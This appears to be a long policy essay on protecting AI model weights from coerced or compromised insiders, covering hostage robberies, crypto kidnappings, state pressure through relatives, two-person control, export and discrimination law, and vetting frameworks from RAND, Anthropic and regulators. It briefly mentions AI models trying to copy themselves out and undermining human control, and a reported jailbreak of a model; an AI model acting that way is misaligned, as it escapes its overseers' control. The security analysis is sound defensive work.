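Banks faced this problem before AI developers did. On the evening of 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of Kevin McMullan, a supervisor at the Northern Bank in Belfast, and Chris Ward, who worked under him. They took McMullan's wife to a place he didn't know and held Ward's family at home. The gang told both men to go to work as normal the next day and directed them by mobile phone. By that evening the two men had moved £26.5 million in cash from the bank's headquarters to the gang's van. The gang left McMullan's wife in a forest, and she needed treatment for hypothermia.

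Both men were authorized to be in the building and to handle the cash. Checks on their debts, friends or opinions would not have warned the bank, because the danger came from what the gang believed the men could do.

The police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it, and no court has held anyone directly responsible. Almost a year after the robbery, police arrested Ward, and prosecutors charged him with robbery, relying in part on a change to the staff rota. They eventually offered no evidence and accepted that the change was a chance decision by management, and the judge acquitted him. Ward complained that the police had held him for longer than the gang had held his family. Employees elsewhere could reasonably conclude from his case that reporting a threat may make them suspects.

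In Dublin in February 2009, a gang held a Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and two other people hostage and forced him to take €7.6 million from the bank. This type of crime is called a tiger kidnapping. Ireland's justice minister criticised the bank for not following established protocols.

Holders of cryptocurrency now face similar attacks, which the industry calls "wrench attacks" after a webcomic joke that a $5 wrench beats strong encryption. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, also from CertiK, counted 72 of them worldwide in 2025, up from 41 in 2024. France has the most. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's organised-crime prosecutors counted 18 cases in 2024 and 67 in 2025. *France Is World’s Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners* (Comben, 2026) reports that the Interior Ministry uses a broad category that includes threats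 and violent theft as well as kidnapping.

| Who counted | Area | 2025 | 2026 | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | World | 39 (January–June) | 52 (January–June) | CertiK |
| CertiK | France | 10 (January–June) | 33 (January–June) | CertiK |
| Interior minister | France | 45 (January–June) | 77 (January–June) | CertiK |
| Interior Ministry | France | No figure | 90 (to mid-August) | Comben |
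| Organised-crime prosecutors | France | 67 (full year) | 47 (January–April); over 70 (January–August) | Loupia |

The official French figures are not fully consistent. The ministry told Comben that it had no comparable figures for 2025 because it started recording these events on 1 January 2026, yet the minister gave a 2025 figure. Still, in all the series, cases were frequent in early 2026 and slowed afterwards. The prosecutors' count, for example, fell from about 12 cases a month in the first four months to around six in the next four.

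CertiK includes only cases it can verify from public sources. It found 33 in France in the first half of 2026, while the minister reported 77. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that public sources miss more than half of the violent cases the authorities know about. They probably miss an even larger share of quiet threats.

Attackers often threaten someone other than the person with the money. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that relatives or acquaintances were the targets in 25 to 30 per cent of attacks by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France, the share was over 40 per cent. Asianet Newsable's *France Emerges As Global Epicenter For Crypto Kidnappings* (2026) describes a case in which kidnappers held a magistrate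 and her 67-year-old mother for about 30 hours because the magistrate's partner had a senior job at a cryptocurrency start-up.

Attackers can also act on wrong or outdated information. Fortune (2026) describes three men who tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours to get $3.5 million from his son, then gave up when they learned that the son did not trade cryptocurrency. RTL's *Pas-de-Calais : une famille séquestrée à son domicile* (2026) reports that in September 2026 four hooded men held a family in northern France and forced the father to transfer €40,000. The target was a former professional in the crypto sector, according to Rahmoune's *Crypto : une famille séquestrée dans le Pas-de-Calais pour obtenir une rançon* (2026). An engineer who gave up access to model weights last year could be targeted in the same way, so a company should continue to protect staff after their access ends.

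Attackers need to know whom to threaten. Chainalysis thinks that leaked data very likely explains the French surge. The authorities allege that a tax official sold confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals, and a breach at the tax-reporting company Waltio exposed the data of about 50,000 users. An AI company's list of people with access to its weights would be valuable to the same sort of buyer, so the company should keep it secret. Staff should not have to disclose their access on a public profile.

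No published case appears to involve a kidnapping for model weights, and the comparison with other robberies has limits. A robber can spend stolen bitcoin but would need a buyer for a model. A victim can send bitcoin in minutes, but a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, and each terabyte takes more than two hours to move over a connection of one gigabit per second, which gives a developer some time to notice. However, after its robbery, the Northern Bank could publish the serial numbers of the £16.5 million it lost in new notes, which made them hard to spend, and a developer has no equivalent way to make stolen weights hard to use.

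### Relatives within a state's reach

A state can coerce a staff member through relatives on its territory. It can use its own laws to question the relatives, refuse them passports or arrest them, for as long as it likes.

In 2023, three human rights groups accused Saudi Arabia of detaining five relatives of a young American in retaliation for a lawsuit, according to i24NEWS's *Rights groups claim Saudi Arabia holding relatives of U.S. citizen as 'retaliation'*. His father had sued members of the royal family on his behalf over a refinery contract. The relatives appeared before a court set up for terrorism cases, where, the groups' representative said, a judge read out their names but no charges. US courts had dismissed the lawsuit by then.

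The groups alleged retaliation for a lawsuit, and nobody claimed that the authorities had demanded secrets. If the account is right, though, it shows that a state can punish relatives for what somebody does abroad, and it could use the same power to back a demand for information. The American response also shows that an outside government may be able to do little. The State Department said it had raised its concerns and would encourage the Saudi government to be clear about the charges.

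Far more people have relatives abroad than are known to have been pressured through them. Of the 67 offenders in Herbig's study who began offending after 1989, 31 had foreign relatives, but coercion played a part in only two of the 67 cases. Most honest people with family abroad will never hear from an intelligence service. The employer depends on the few who do to report the contact.

### What helps a threatened employee

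An employee under threat has to choose between complying and telling someone. They will weigh the danger to their family, the chance that anyone can help and what will happen to them at work. The employer has full control over the last of these, so it should start there.

Blame-free reporting means nobody loses pay, promotion or standing for reporting a threat, even if the report reveals the secret behind it. The promise should also cover a person who has already done something minor under pressure. Otherwise the coercer can use the first act to force a second. Under the US clearance guidelines, prompt reporting of threats already counts in a person's favour, but employees who remember Ward's arrest will want the employer's promise in writing.

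The promise cannot bind prosecutors, and the company should say so. A thief could also falsely claim to have acted under threat, so someone still has to investigate. The investigation can go ahead while the person is on full pay and without access, provided that the company doesn't treat the lack of a witness as evidence of lying, since threats rarely have witnesses.

Families need protection within hours. A company can arrange somewhere safe to stay, security at home and a person on call at night, and pay for them without waiting for proof. This is far easier for a partner in the same city than for a parent abroad. For the engineer's father, the company may be able to offer only legal help, contact with diplomats or help moving, which an elderly man recovering from a stroke may not want.

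Somebody at the company should already know whom to call in the police or security services if an employee is threatened. In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia extorted about $3 million in digital currency from a South Korean man's family, and CertiK reports that the authorities later froze and recovered most of it. They could not have frozen or recovered a copied file, so an AI company needs the call to come before the weights are transferred. A named contact doesn't guarantee a quick response, and an employee may distrust the police, especially if the person making the threat works for a government.

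AI companies also depend on information about threats seen at other companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. It ranks sharing information and incidents second among its ten most important priorities. Personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI appears elsewhere in the agenda but not in the top ten. If one developer's engineers start receiving threats, hearing about it that week would help other developers more than better credit checks would.

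Staff need briefings to make use of the other measures against coercion. They need to know that a threat can come through a relative, what to say, whom to tell, and that the company will not ask them to put themselves in danger. Family members need some of this information too, since they are often easier targets and have had less training. Briefings can't guarantee that a frightened person will report a threat, and nobody has good evidence on how many do.

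### Two-person control

Under two-person control, a sensitive action such as copying a full set of weights needs two authorised people. This reduces what a coercer can gain from forcing one of them. It also lets a threatened employee say truthfully that they can't do it alone.

A simple model shows how much a two-person rule changes a coercer's incentives. Let V be the value of the weights to the coercer, c the cost and risk of coercing one person, and p the chance that the coercion works. Coercing one person is worthwhile if pV is greater than c, so V must exceed c/p. If the coercer needs two people, and success with one is independent of success with the other, V must exceed 2c/p², which is higher by a factor of 2/p.

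If a threat works a quarter of the time, two-person control makes the value the weights must have for coercion to be worthwhile eight times as high. If it works 80 per cent of the time, the factor is only two and a half. The rule is therefore a strong defence against vague threats and clumsy blackmail, but a much weaker one against people who hold hostages. A state may also value the weights so highly that neither increase would deter it.

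A second person also makes a report more likely. If each has a 40 per cent chance of telling somebody, and the two decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. Blame-free reporting and two-person control thus strengthen each other. In practice the two chances are not fully independent, because colleagues hear the same rumours about what happened to the last person who came forward.

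The rule deters only attackers who know about it and believe it. A company can publish the rule while keeping employees' names secret, but this would not have deterred the men who tortured the 74-year-old, because they would not have checked whether such a rule existed. The rule must also cover the people who can change the permissions, since otherwise a coercer only has to find one of them. It also puts another employee and their family at risk.

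The Northern Bank gang coerced two men by taking both of their families hostage, so requiring two signatures would not have stopped the robbery. CertiK recommends that signers be in different places, that large transfers be delayed for a set period, and that someone other than the threatened person be able to freeze them. An AI developer could apply all of these measures to bulk copies of its weights. It could also reduce the number of possible victims by giving most staff only RAND's restricted interface, so that they have no weights to hand over.

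These measures make it harder to coerce two people, but a large enough gang, or a state holding relatives of both, could still do it. A waiting period also prolongs hostages' captivity, because kidnappers who must wait two days for a file will hold them until it arrives. The company and the police should agree in advance what a threatened employee may say and do during the wait.

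## Foreign ties and nationality

Some states can threaten an employee's relatives, and citizenship is much easier to check than whether such a threat has been made. A government or employer may therefore want to keep foreign citizens away from powerful models without waiting for any sign of pressure. In June 2026 the US government kept foreign citizens away from two models for 18 days, though officials seem to have been thinking mainly of customers.

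### The June 2026 licence requirement

On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before transferring its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 model to any foreign person, in the United States or elsewhere. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a weaker version of Mythos 5, to the public. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not screen by nationality, so it disabled both models for all users. Its foreign staff also lost access, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on the national security law site Just Security.

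According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards on Fable 5. It replied that the examples it had seen were minor and that other public models could do the same. Neither explanation concerned how Anthropic's foreign staff had behaved.

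On 26 June, Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), his letter did not mention Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff apparently needed a licence for the weaker model but not the stronger one. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both on 30 June. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The reported terms included no new checks on staff.

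The order therefore provides little evidence about insider risk, but it showed that a developer could lose the use of its foreign staff overnight. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. A presidential memorandum that month instead offered companies help with vetting.

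### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civil and military uses. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), that country is the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology there.

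The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees or people granted asylum. In an example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian citizen who becomes British counts as British, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are separate rules for military technology, are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

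The June order went well beyond the ordinary rule by applying to all foreign persons, whether Canadian or Chinese, and by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), Mayer Brown lawyers call both steps unprecedented and point to three earlier BIS opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code, so the company has not released any technology to them.

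That argument doesn't cover the people who handle the weights. According to the same essay, giving a foreign employee access to the weights probably is a release. But a release needs a licence only if the government controls the item. A January 2025 rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. At present, a developer may need no licence for a foreign engineer who works with weights, until it receives a letter like the one Anthropic received.

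An employer that needs a licence must apply separately for each person and submit a detailed résumé that covers military service and explains any gaps. BIS approves the application unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. Once a year the employer must report whether the person's visa or job has changed. This continuing check covers only those details, so if the engineer from the earlier example held such a licence, her employer would have to report a new visa but not that her father now depended on foreign officials. If she received a green card in the month of his stroke, the yearly reports would stop.

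### What a technology control plan contains

Companies that handle controlled technology write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and how the company enforces this. BIS looks for six elements:

- management commitment to export compliance
- a physical security plan
- an information security plan
- personnel screening procedures
- training and awareness
- self-evaluation

Just Security argues that AI developers should adapt these plans. A model can produce controlled information on request, for example during a test of whether it can help design a weapon. Logs of who opened which file would not record this, so the company should also log staff prompts and the model's outputs.

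Just Security also proposes matching the depth of personnel checks to the harm a person could do. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous checks, based on the government's clearance guidelines and including continuous vetting.

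Grading of this kind leaves the company with a lot of discretion. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, is about tiers of outside users, but its questions also apply to tiers of staff: who sets them, on what published criteria, and what someone who is denied access can do about it.

### The case for restricting by nationality

Supporters of a nationality rule can make a serious argument. Some states have strong reasons to want the weights of a leading model, and they can threaten an employee's relatives or punish the employee on their next visit home. A threatened employee may be too frightened to tell anyone, and if they hand over the weights, nobody can recover them. Supporters can argue that the employer should therefore restrict access by nationality, which it can check, because it can't detect the threat itself. The employee would lose one kind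 of access, which is much less serious than losing their liberty, and could keep the same pay.

The arms-export rules are a precedent for a nationality rule, since the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A nationality rule is also harder to evade than one requiring staff to report foreign contacts, because someone secretly working for a foreign state will not report those contacts.

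Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that the technology sector had far fewer federal safeguards than other industries and called this a national security threat. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported her comments alongside two recent cases. A former Google engineer was found guilty in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has not been convicted.

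The Google case shows that theft of AI secrets for a foreign state's benefit is a real risk, but not how common it is among people with foreign ties. The accused OpenAI engineer is a Saudi citizen but a permanent resident of the United States, so the deemed-export rule did not apply to him. The June order would not have applied to him either, because it used the same definition of a foreign person. Mint's account does not mention a foreign state behind the alleged recording.

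### The substantive-contacts test

Section 126.18 of the US arms-export rules (ITAR) also offers an alternative to judging people by nationality. It lets foreign companies that lawfully receive American military technology share it with employees from third countries without seeking US government approval each time. The employees must either hold a clearance from the host government or be screened by the company and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An American AI developer could use this test only by analogy.

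Under eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, the company must screen for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as Iran, North Korea and China. These include:

- regular travel there
- recent or continuing contact with the country's agents, brokers or nationals
- continued allegiance to the country
- business relationships with people there
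- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- any other act that suggests a risk of diversion

Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but the company must presume that an employee who has substantive contacts with the most restricted countries poses a risk, unless the State Department decides otherwise. Read literally, "continuing contact with nationals" could include a weekly call to a parent.

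When the State Department introduced the test, it wrote in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) that it did not intend to deny access solely because of family contacts that posed no risk of diversion, and that travel would not automatically disqualify anyone. Contact with officials or agents of a restricted government would receive closer scrutiny, whether or not they were relatives.

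*Implementation Considerations* (2011), guidance for companies using the rule, includes a 17-question sample questionnaire. Staff are asked whether relatives work for a foreign government, whether they receive money from abroad, and whether anyone has ever asked them for controlled information. Past or present employment by a restricted government would generally disqualify a person. Staff must also agree to report any later approach promptly, which makes the test useful as a continuing check.

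During the consultation, one commenter defended the older nationality standard by citing the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the standard would not have affected their cases, and that all three would have failed the substantive-contacts test. The first point is strong evidence against relying on current citizenship. The second is weaker, because officials made that judgement after investigators had uncovered the contacts. An employer with only a questionnaire might not have discovered them, since all three had good reason to lie.

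### How much foreign ties predict

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a count by MacroPolo, a former think tank that tracked AI talent, in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. The 70 per cent includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are foreign persons under export law must be smaller. No company publishes its own figure.

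A warning sign that applies to 70 per cent of a company's researchers can only be weak evidence that any one of them would steal. Even if every thief came from that 70 per cent, someone in it would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely to steal as the average researcher. If one researcher in 1,000 would steal, the rate among those with the sign would be about 1.4 in 1,000. Excluding all of them would prevent every theft in this extreme case, but the company would lose most of its researchers.

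The link between foreign ties and spying is probably much weaker than it looks. Only 46 per cent of the most recent spies in Herbig's study had foreign relatives on record, so a rule about nationality or family abroad would have done nothing about the rest. Foreign relatives were probably less common among government staff as a whole, so having them may well have been linked to a higher risk there. But at an AI company where half the staff have relatives abroad, the same 46 per cent would not indicate a higher risk. Coercion was rare in those cases, so any extra risk from foreign ties probably came mostly through loyalty or opportunity, which weakens arguments based on leverage.

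The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the risks of focusing on one country. It targeted economic espionage and trade secret theft, but it also led to charges against academics accused of hiding Chinese affiliations. A judge acquitted one of them, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. The department ended the programme after complaints that it encouraged bias.

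Donovan (2026), a former White House official for research security, writes in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that the link between concealing foreign ties and espionage was difficult to establish in court, and that China has used the failed prosecutions to divide the US government from academics and Asian Americans. Those failures don't prove that the accused had no improper contacts, and they provide little evidence about thefts from companies. They are better evidence of how people respond to such prosecutions. Staff who think the authorities will treat an undeclared affiliation as spying have less reason to correct an incomplete form or report an approach from a foreign official.

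Excluding people can also send their skills elsewhere. Donovan's main example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies. He went on to build China's missile and space programmes. This is only one case, and nobody knows what he would have done if he had stayed. Donovan's recent examples include an OpenAI researcher who moved to Canada after failing to get a green card. The United States lost a researcher in that case, but hardly to a hostile state.

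How much talent a company would lose under a nationality rule depends on what the rule restricts. A ban on using the company's best models would stop foreign researchers from doing their jobs, and many would leave. A ban on copying the weights would affect far fewer people, most of whom could keep working through the restricted interface that RAND proposed. The loss of talent is therefore a strong argument against an order like the one of 12 June, but a much weaker one against tight limits on raw weights. If the interface works, though, the company can apply those limits to Americans too, which makes a nationality rule less necessary.

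### Standing facts and changes

Birthplace never changes, so an employer learns nothing new from it after the first suitability decision. Raising it in a continuing check every year would make the same person answer the same suspicion repeatedly. But contact with an official, the detention of a relative or a job offer from a state body can change the pressure on someone within a day.

| Fact about an employee | Standing or new | Reasonable use in a continuing check |
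|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | Standing | None |
| Parents live abroad | Standing | Record it once, so that later events make sense |
| The authorities detain a parent | New | Review access at once and offer help |
| A brother joins a foreign security ministry | New | Ask about contact between them and agree what to report |
| A state institute offers a paid post or lecture | New | Ask the employee to report it before accepting |
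| A foreign official asks about the employee's work | New | Report it the same day and involve the authorities |
| The employee moves to a job with access to weights | New access | Review foreign contacts, whatever the person's nationality |

Knowing about employees' existing foreign ties still helps an employer interpret new information. A report that a foreign government has begun arresting emigrants' relatives matters only to staff with relatives there, and the company can warn them quickly if it knows who they are. This comes close to treating people as a group, so the response matters. A briefing and a named contact help everyone concerned, but suspending them all would punish people to whom nothing has happened.

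A check that looks for changes will not catch someone who worked for a foreign intelligence service before the company hired them and has hidden it since, because nothing in that person's life needs to change. Screening at hiring, activity monitoring and two-person control have to deal with that risk. A nationality rule would catch only those among them who kept a foreign passport.

### What discrimination law allows

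US law distinguishes national origin (where a person or their ancestors come from) from citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin in hiring, dismissal or the conditions of work. That would normally cover removing access that someone needs for their job. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship as such, but an employer may not use citizenship as a cover for discriminating by national origin.

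A separate immigration statute forbids employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status when hiring or dismissing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Employers may limit jobs to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII has its own exception for jobs subject to a national security requirement under a statute or executive order. A company's own view that foreigners are risky does not meet either exception.

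US export law gives employers limited grounds for restricting foreign staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that its regulations do not prohibit or regulate the hiring of foreign nationals. In one BIS example, a company may employ an Indian citizen who spent three years at an organisation on a US trade blacklist, and needs a licence only before releasing technology controlled for India. A developer can therefore keep someone on a work visa away from controlled technology while it waits for a licence. It cannot use the deemed-export rule to justify restricting a green-card holder or a refugee, because the rule does not apply to them.

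The safest policy under these laws is to ask everyone in a given role the same questions about foreign contacts and to base decisions on the answers. An engineer born in Ohio whose husband works for a foreign ministry would have to report that, while a colleague born in Shanghai with no such contact would have nothing to report. Even uniform questions can disproportionately affect people of some origins, so the employer should be able to show that each question relates to the job. That would be hard to show for "Where were you born?" but much easier for "Has any foreign official asked you about your work since your last review?"

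## What AI developers and governments now require

The most detailed descriptions of ongoing suitability checks for AI developers' staff are in proposals that no company has to follow. The laws that bind developers leave most decisions about these checks to the company. The companies' own publications deal more with the kinds of insider they expect to stop than with rechecking the staff they already trust.

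### Laws and codes that bind developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the most advanced AI models. Their texts are substantially identical, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Each developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. It must review whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or starts using it extensively in-house. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

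Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, but a developer has to follow whatever it writes. A company that promised to rescreen its storage administrators every year would have to do so, but one that made no such promise could comply without rechecking anyone. This may give cautious legal departments a reason to promise little. SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents after they happen, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, according to Delaney and colleagues.

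The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. A code of practice, written with extensive input from AI companies, explains how to comply. Companies that sign the code must protect against insider threats, both from people and from models that try to copy themselves out. They must also give the European AI Office a description of all their security measures. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

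Insiders already have access, so a duty to protect against them cannot end at recruitment. But the clause that Delaney and colleagues quote sets no interval for rechecking staff, and they note that the Act itself does not state explicitly whether it covers a company's internal use of a model.

The federal government continuously vets American staff who hold clearances for classified projects. The June 2026 licence requirement cut foreign staff off from two models for 18 days but added no checks on those staff.

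### What a report on insiders should contain

Because the laws leave so much open, Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for the reports. It divides the insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers how much a company's internal models would help someone do serious harm, compared with models that anyone can use. Under motive, a company would report:

- how it checks people's backgrounds before hiring them for high-risk roles
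- any breaches of security rules, whether or not the person meant harm
- how it flags, reviews and responds to worrying behaviour
- how many people it flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow

Under opportunity, it would give the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It would also state whether staff learn to recognise coercion and whether they have a confidential way to report that they think somebody is targeting them.

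Answers to these questions would give a regulator far more information than the laws require, but the question on background checks covers only hiring. A company could describe an excellent entry check without mentioning that it last checked some of its engineers six years ago. Asking how many of the people with access to the weights the company has rechecked in the past year would close this gap.

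The guide also treats a low number of flagged people, alongside thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence of safety. A low number is hard to accept as evidence without knowing how well the company detects problems. A company that checked 300 people the way the US government does could expect 13 or 14 alerts a year. If it reported none, its staff might be unusually trouble-free, or its system might be missing most problems.

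Delaney and colleagues recommend sending the insider section to regulators confidentially, since the details could help a malicious employee. This is sensible, but it would prevent outsiders from comparing one company's checks with another's.

### Which insiders the companies expect to stop

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which insiders it does not claim to protect against. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, includes a level of protection called the ASL-3 Security Standard. At first, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats this standard covers. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, and described the change as minor.

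The new wording excludes considerably more people. An insider now falls outside the standard if they are either highly sophisticated or compromised by a state, whereas the old wording required both. The standard is therefore no longer meant to stop a skilled engineer acting alone, or an unskilled administrator bribed by an intelligence service.

In the earlier example, if officials in the engineer's father's country threatened him to get the weights from her, she would be a state-compromised insider, and the standard would not cover her. Many government checks on trusted staff are meant to detect cases like hers.

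The exclusion still applied in early 2026. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of that February, in which the company wrote that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". An exclusion limits what a company claims, but the people excluded may still face access limits and monitoring. The admission is more useful to a regulator than a general assurance that the company takes insider risk seriously.

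Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on risk reports and their external review. The reviewers would be well placed to ask how the company checks staff whom its standard does not claim to stop.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published frameworks, and Delaney and colleagues cite a passage from each. The OpenAI passage calls for safeguards robust to malicious actors inside or outside the company. The Google DeepMind passage gives examples of safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, so it concerns the model's behaviour rather than the employees'. Neither passage commits the company to rechecking staff after hiring.

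### The American offer of help with vetting

The US government has offered to help developers vet staff but has not required them to accept. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include intelligence on threats, joint tests of a company's defences, better security for data centres, and help with vetting staff. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the arrangement is voluntary.

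The memorandum mentions vetting only in the phrase "assisting with personnel vetting". It doesn't specify whether this help covers applicants, existing staff or both, and it gives companies and employees no enforceable rights. The clause also doesn't require the agencies to publish any agreements they reach.

The offer could still matter a lot, because private employers cannot search intelligence or terrorism databases themselves. One warning from an agency about an engineer's contact might achieve more than years of commercial credit checks. But defence contractors have waited a long time for a policy on sharing insider threat information, so AI developers have little reason to expect quick answers.

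### RAND's measures for each security level

In 2024, RAND set out measures for staff at each of its five security levels. The table lists what each level adds to the ones below it.

| Level | Main measures for staff | Do they recheck people after hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic security training for new staff | No |
| SL2 | Regular training for everyone; practice phishing attacks | Only whether staff follow security rules |
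| SL3 | Background checks for all; "extensive screening every six months" for people with access to weights or sensitive systems; training in what to report | Yes |
| SL4 | A more advanced insider threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors and others with influence | Yes |
| SL5 | Protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material; supervised physical access for everyone | Yes, through the lower levels |

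Screening staff every six months takes a lot of work, which RAND reduces partly by restricting access. At SL3, no more than 20 people may have access that lets them copy the weights. Up to 50 more may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. If all three groups were full and nobody belonged to two of them, the company would have to screen 170 people twice a year. Those 340 screenings would come to more than one per working day, not counting people with access to other sensitive systems. RAND does not specify what an extensive screening includes, so the cost could vary widely.

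RAND also wants staff to know what to report and how. According to a US Defense Department report it cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. This supports training colleagues, though people may have noticed the behaviour only after the theft.

Any scheme based on reporting has the problem that the company doesn't know how many people stay silent. At SL3, RAND would prefer the security team to stage suspicious approaches and see whether employees report them. This would give the company an estimate of how many people report simple approaches. That estimate would not apply to someone whose family is under threat, who has much stronger reasons to stay silent.

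RAND introduces personal protection only at SL5, the level for defending against the most capable states, which seems late. Criminal gangs kidnap the relatives of cryptocurrency holders, and RAND includes criminal syndicates among the attackers at SL3. A company that followed the levels in order could screen its staff every six months for years before it arranged any protection for them.

RAND uses its security levels to relate security measures to likely results, and explicitly says they are not a standard. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. On the top two, their opinions ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop any attacker to thinking nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They disagreed most about measures likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture, which probably include many of the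 checks on staff.

### Stricter rules for research know-how

RAND's 2026 framework for protecting research know-how builds on the measures for securing weights and goes much further into employees' lives. It draws on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants. Participants repeatedly named human intelligence threats as their top concern.

At level 3, the framework adds background screening for new staff in relevant roles and random checks of workspaces and devices. At level 4, staff must get approval for international travel and disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion. A security team also combines building-entry logs with information about travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content of communications. People in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate duties, so that someone else temporarily does their work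 and may notice anything odd.

The relationship rule is broader and vaguer than the rule for people with US security clearances, who must report close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals. An engineer can tell whether her new partner is a foreign citizen much more easily than she can judge whether a friendship "could present" a risk of coercion. As a result, a conscientious person might report dozens of friends while a careless one reports nobody.

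Level 5 restricts certain research to people with clearances from a single country, bars routine sharing with foreign nationals on the staff, and may require people to live on site. This is close to the nationality rule that would make a company lose many of its researchers. RAND presents the highest levels as very burdensome options and doesn't recommend that every developer adopt them.

Even at level 4, the framework relies mainly on dividing information into compartments to limit what a planted agent can take, because such agents are hard to detect.

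### Five tiers in the SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for rechecking staff who can reach model weights. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not imply that they endorse the standard or that either company has adopted it.

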